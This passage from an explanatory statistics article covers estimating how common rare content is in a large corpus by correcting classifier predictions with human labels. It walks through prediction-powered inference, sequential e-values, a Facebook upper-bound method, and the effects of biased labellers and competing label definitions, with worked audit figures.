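The 95 percent margin, for n labelled documents and N others, is:

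margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (human label − prediction) / n + variance of predictions / N)

When N is in the hundreds of millions, the second term is negligible, so the margin depends on how often the classifier disagrees with the human labels and how many documents people label.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. They used it to combine a small survey with information available for a whole population.

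For rare content, the basic formula can be worse than ignoring the classifier. In the worked audit, its margin is 0.22 points, compared with 0.18 for the human labels alone. The classifier makes about 130 mistakes in 10,000 documents, but only about 90 documents have the property, so the correction is noisier than a direct count. For a rare property, the basic formula helps only if the classifier's precision is above roughly 50 percent, and here it is 40 percent.

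A later version, known as PPI++, solves this problem by giving the classifier less weight:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average prediction over the corpus − average prediction over the labelled documents)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the classifier. The best value here is about 0.4. If the random sample contained 2.2 percent flagged documents instead of 2 percent, it would probably also contain too many documents with the property, and the formula would lower the estimate by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 percentage points.

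| How the auditor uses 10,000 labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered formula | 0.22 |
| Random sample, human labels only | 0.18 |
| Random sample, λ = 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged | 0.09 |
| 2,400 flagged and 7,600 unflagged | 0.08 |

For this audit, choosing which documents people read therefore helps more than adjusting the formula afterwards. Keeping the classifier's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports this for regressions on text labelled by language models. In the worked audit, predicting 0.4 for every flagged document and 0.001 for every other document would give the basic formula a margin of 0.15 points without tuning.

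An auditor can also calculate how many labels a desired margin requires. A margin of 0.05 points would take about 25,500 labels with Neyman allocation, or 137,000 with random sampling and no classifier. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this kind of planning and warns that researchers who treat predictions as human labels will plan samples that are too small.

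### When the correction is valid

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how accurate the classifier is. In its standard form it has three other requirements:

1. The labelled documents must be a random sample from the corpus under audit. If some documents have a higher chance of selection than others, the auditor must know those chances, and none can be zero.
2. The classifier must not have learned from the labelled documents. If it did, its mistakes on them will probably be rarer than on the rest of the corpus. An auditor who wants to train on them can split them into parts and test each part with a classifier trained on the others.
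3. The human labels must be correct.

The auditor measures the classifier's errors on the corpus itself and so doesn't need to borrow error rates from elsewhere, as auditors often do with the Rogan-Gladen formula. A better classifier still makes the result more precise. In simulations in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019), more accurate classifiers gave shorter intervals, and simple versions of the Rogan-Gladen correction gave the longest intervals of the methods tested.

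Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to reach a conclusion with and without predictions. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with predictions and 449 without. The saving was proportionally smaller in a study of income and private health insurance, which needed 5,569 labels with predictions and 6,653 without. When they treated the predictions as true measurements, the resulting intervals missed the correct answer in every application. None of these applications involved ideology or values, for which the third requirement is much harder to meet.

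An auditor who compares two corpora needs a separate correction for each, just as with error rates. Mozer notes that collecting more labels does not reduce the bias from a shared correction.

### Checking in batches and stopping early

An auditor may want to check the results after every few hundred labels and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable for this, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

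*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extends the method to repeated checking. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis, for example that the prevalence is 1 percent. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent, however long the betting goes on. The 95 percent interval therefore contains every prevalence whose e-value is still below 20.

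For each document, the procedure works like this:

1. The classifier predicts the label.
2. A program decides at random, with a known probability, whether a person reads the document.
3. If nobody reads it, the prediction determines how the bet pays out. If a person does, the program adds a correction for the difference between the label and the prediction. It gives this correction extra weight to make up for the documents that nobody read.
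4. The auditor can then retrain the classifier or change the checking probability for later documents.

Csillag and colleagues tried this on the prevalence of diabetes, using survey answers to predict who had the disease. They had to limit their bets so that most people's diagnoses could go unchecked. Smaller bets make evidence build up more slowly, which is a particular drawback for rare properties.

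*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for language models as labellers. The program learns where human labels are hard to predict and sends more of those documents to people. In a simulation, this worked better than checking the documents on which the models were unsure or disagreed. Checking where the models disagreed was much worse than checking at random, because several models can give the same wrong answer.

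They also tested the method on 8,296 news articles that people had labelled left, centre or right. They scored these labels 0, 0.5 and 1, and the average was 0.52, a slight lean to the right. Three inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied predictions. To get an interval 0.06 wide, the method needed 1,032 human labels on average, compared with 1,342 for the best competing method.

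That interval extends 0.03 either way, which is usually too wide to show that the collection leaned right. Even the narrowest interval in the test extended about 0.02 either way, roughly the size of the lean. The articles were all news, so the savings may be different for a web corpus in which political text is rare.

Being able to stop at any time requires a wider interval. In the researchers' simulation with 10,000 items, the interval was 0.054 wide when it had to remain valid every time they checked the results, but 0.034 wide when they calculated it only once at the end. An auditor who has already decided to buy exactly 10,000 labels gets a more precise result by waiting for all of them and then calculating the interval once.

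### Facebook's upper bound

Social media companies face a similar problem when they estimate how much content breaks their rules. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe a method that Facebook researchers developed and put into use on a large network. For rare violations, the company reports an upper bound instead of a best estimate. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

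1. Sort all content into five to ten buckets by classifier score, each covering an equal range of scores.
2. Pool the human labels from the past 30 days, about 1,000 a day for each type of violation.
3. Estimate the violation rate in each bucket with a Bayesian model, which combines the labels with a starting assumption. With ten buckets, the starting assumption has the same weight as a tenth of a violating label and a tenth of a harmless one in each bucket.
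4. Weight each bucket's rate by its share of all content and add them up.
5. Report the value that the model gives a 97.5 percent probability of being at or above the true prevalence.

With flagged and unflagged documents as the only two buckets, the worked audit would get an upper bound of about 1.00 percent.

The classifier's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the method estimates the calibration curve, which gives the actual chance of a violation at each score. This curve can fall as well as rise as the score increases. But the method assumes that the chance is the same throughout a bucket, and pooling a month of labels assumes that the curve doesn't change much during that month. The second version uses 100 narrower buckets and assumes that neighbouring buckets have similar rates.

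The starting assumption keeps the model from estimating a rate of zero for a bucket with no observed violations. It can also have a large effect where labels are scarce. If a bucket's only label is "harmless," the ten-bucket model estimates that 8 percent of the bucket's content breaks the rules. If that bucket holds 0.1 percent of all content, this adds 0.008 percentage points to the estimated overall prevalence, which is a lot when the true prevalence is 0.03 percent.

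Torabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels. At a prevalence of 0.03 percent and with more than 20,000 labels, the bound was too low about 2.5 percent of the time, as intended. The company's previous method, which repeatedly resampled the labelled data, usually exceeded that rate. For another type of violation, with a prevalence of 0.26 percent, 30,000 labels were not enough for any method. The new methods needed about 50,000 and the old one at least 100,000. A number of labels that is enough for one kind of content may therefore be too few for another.

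### When the labellers share a bias

Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, all these methods correct the classifier towards the human labels, so any bias the labellers share stays in the estimate.

Suppose the true prevalence in the worked audit is 0.90 percent, and the same 10,000 documents go to labellers who miss 30 percent of cases but raise no false alarms. They would mark about 1,400 flagged documents as positive instead of 2,000, and three or four unflagged ones instead of five. The estimate would fall to 0.63 percent, with a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from perfect labellers, but it excludes the true value.

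If the auditor knew that the labellers caught exactly 70 percent of cases, dividing the estimate by 0.7 would correct it. If the auditor knew only that they caught between 60 and 90 percent, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.05 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

False alarms matter most in the unflagged group. Labellers who wrongly marked one clean document in 1,000 would produce about five hits there even if the classifier had missed nothing. The auditor should therefore have several people reread the five unflagged hits, which takes minutes and could remove up to 980,000 documents from the estimate.

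To find cases that the labellers missed, an expert has to read some documents they marked as clean, as well as the hits. The flagged group is the best place to look, because the labellers who miss 30 percent of cases would reject 3,600 flagged documents, of which 600 have the property. An expert who reread 200 of the 3,600 at random would find about 33 of these. The auditor could then estimate the labellers' miss rate, though it might differ for unflagged documents.

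In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) build this kind of expert review into the estimate. They simulated corpora of 50,000 items, with two people labelling a random tenth and an expert deciding the correct label for about a quarter of those. The expert saw more of the items on which the two people disagreed, but also some on which they agreed, because otherwise the expert would never find mistakes that both people had made.

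In the scenario Chew and Williams call realistic, about 43 percent of items had the property. When they corrected the classifier with the two people's combined labels, the average error over 1,000 simulations was 0.1 points. But the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true prevalence just 57 percent of the time, probably because the simulated labellers had different biases in each run. Adding the expert's decisions raised this coverage to 95 percent but made the interval about 2.5 times as wide. They caution that any bias in the expert's own decisions remains.

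A classifier can also make the same mistakes as people. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that ambiguous tasks cause people and language models to make the same systematic errors. If both overlook irony, for example, the correction based on human labels will show no error on ironic documents.

### Two panels and a range

An expert can't settle every dispute between labellers, because two groups may be applying different definitions. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods account for mistakes in labels but not for the choice of definition. They also assume that an expert can tell a text's true label by reading it, which may be impossible if the text lacks information the definition requires.

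Suppose two panels read the same 10,000 documents. Panel A gives the labels in the original audit. Panel B uses a broader definition and marks everything that panel A marks, plus another 1,000 flagged documents and 15 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged documents marked | Unflagged documents marked | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2,000 | 5 | 0.90% | 0.81–0.99% |
| Panel B | 3,000 | 20 | 1.59% | 1.42–1.77% |
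| Average of both | 2,500 | 12.5 | 1.25% | 1.13–1.36% |

The interval for the average contains neither panel's estimate, and it is narrower than panel B's interval. A better report would give both estimates and a range from 0.81 to 1.77 percent, which covers each panel's sampling error and the gap between the two estimates. The range still does not account for cases that both panels miss.

The auditor can often learn why the panels disagree by reading a few documents. The 15 extra unflagged documents account for over 40 percent of the gap between the panels because each represents many others. If the panels read those 15 together, they may find that some labels were mistakes. If the remaining disagreements depend on one question, such as whether quoting a slogan counts as expressing it, the auditor can publish a separate estimate for each answer.

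A language model can help to find such questions before anyone pays for human labels. In the definition study, a model labeled the same texts under competing definitions and under reworded versions of a single definition. If switching definitions changes many more labels than rewording does, the choice of definition matters and the auditor should settle it first. The model could also answer "indeterminate". This option would be just as useful for human panels, since it separates documents that people disagree about from documents that don't contain enough information to decide.
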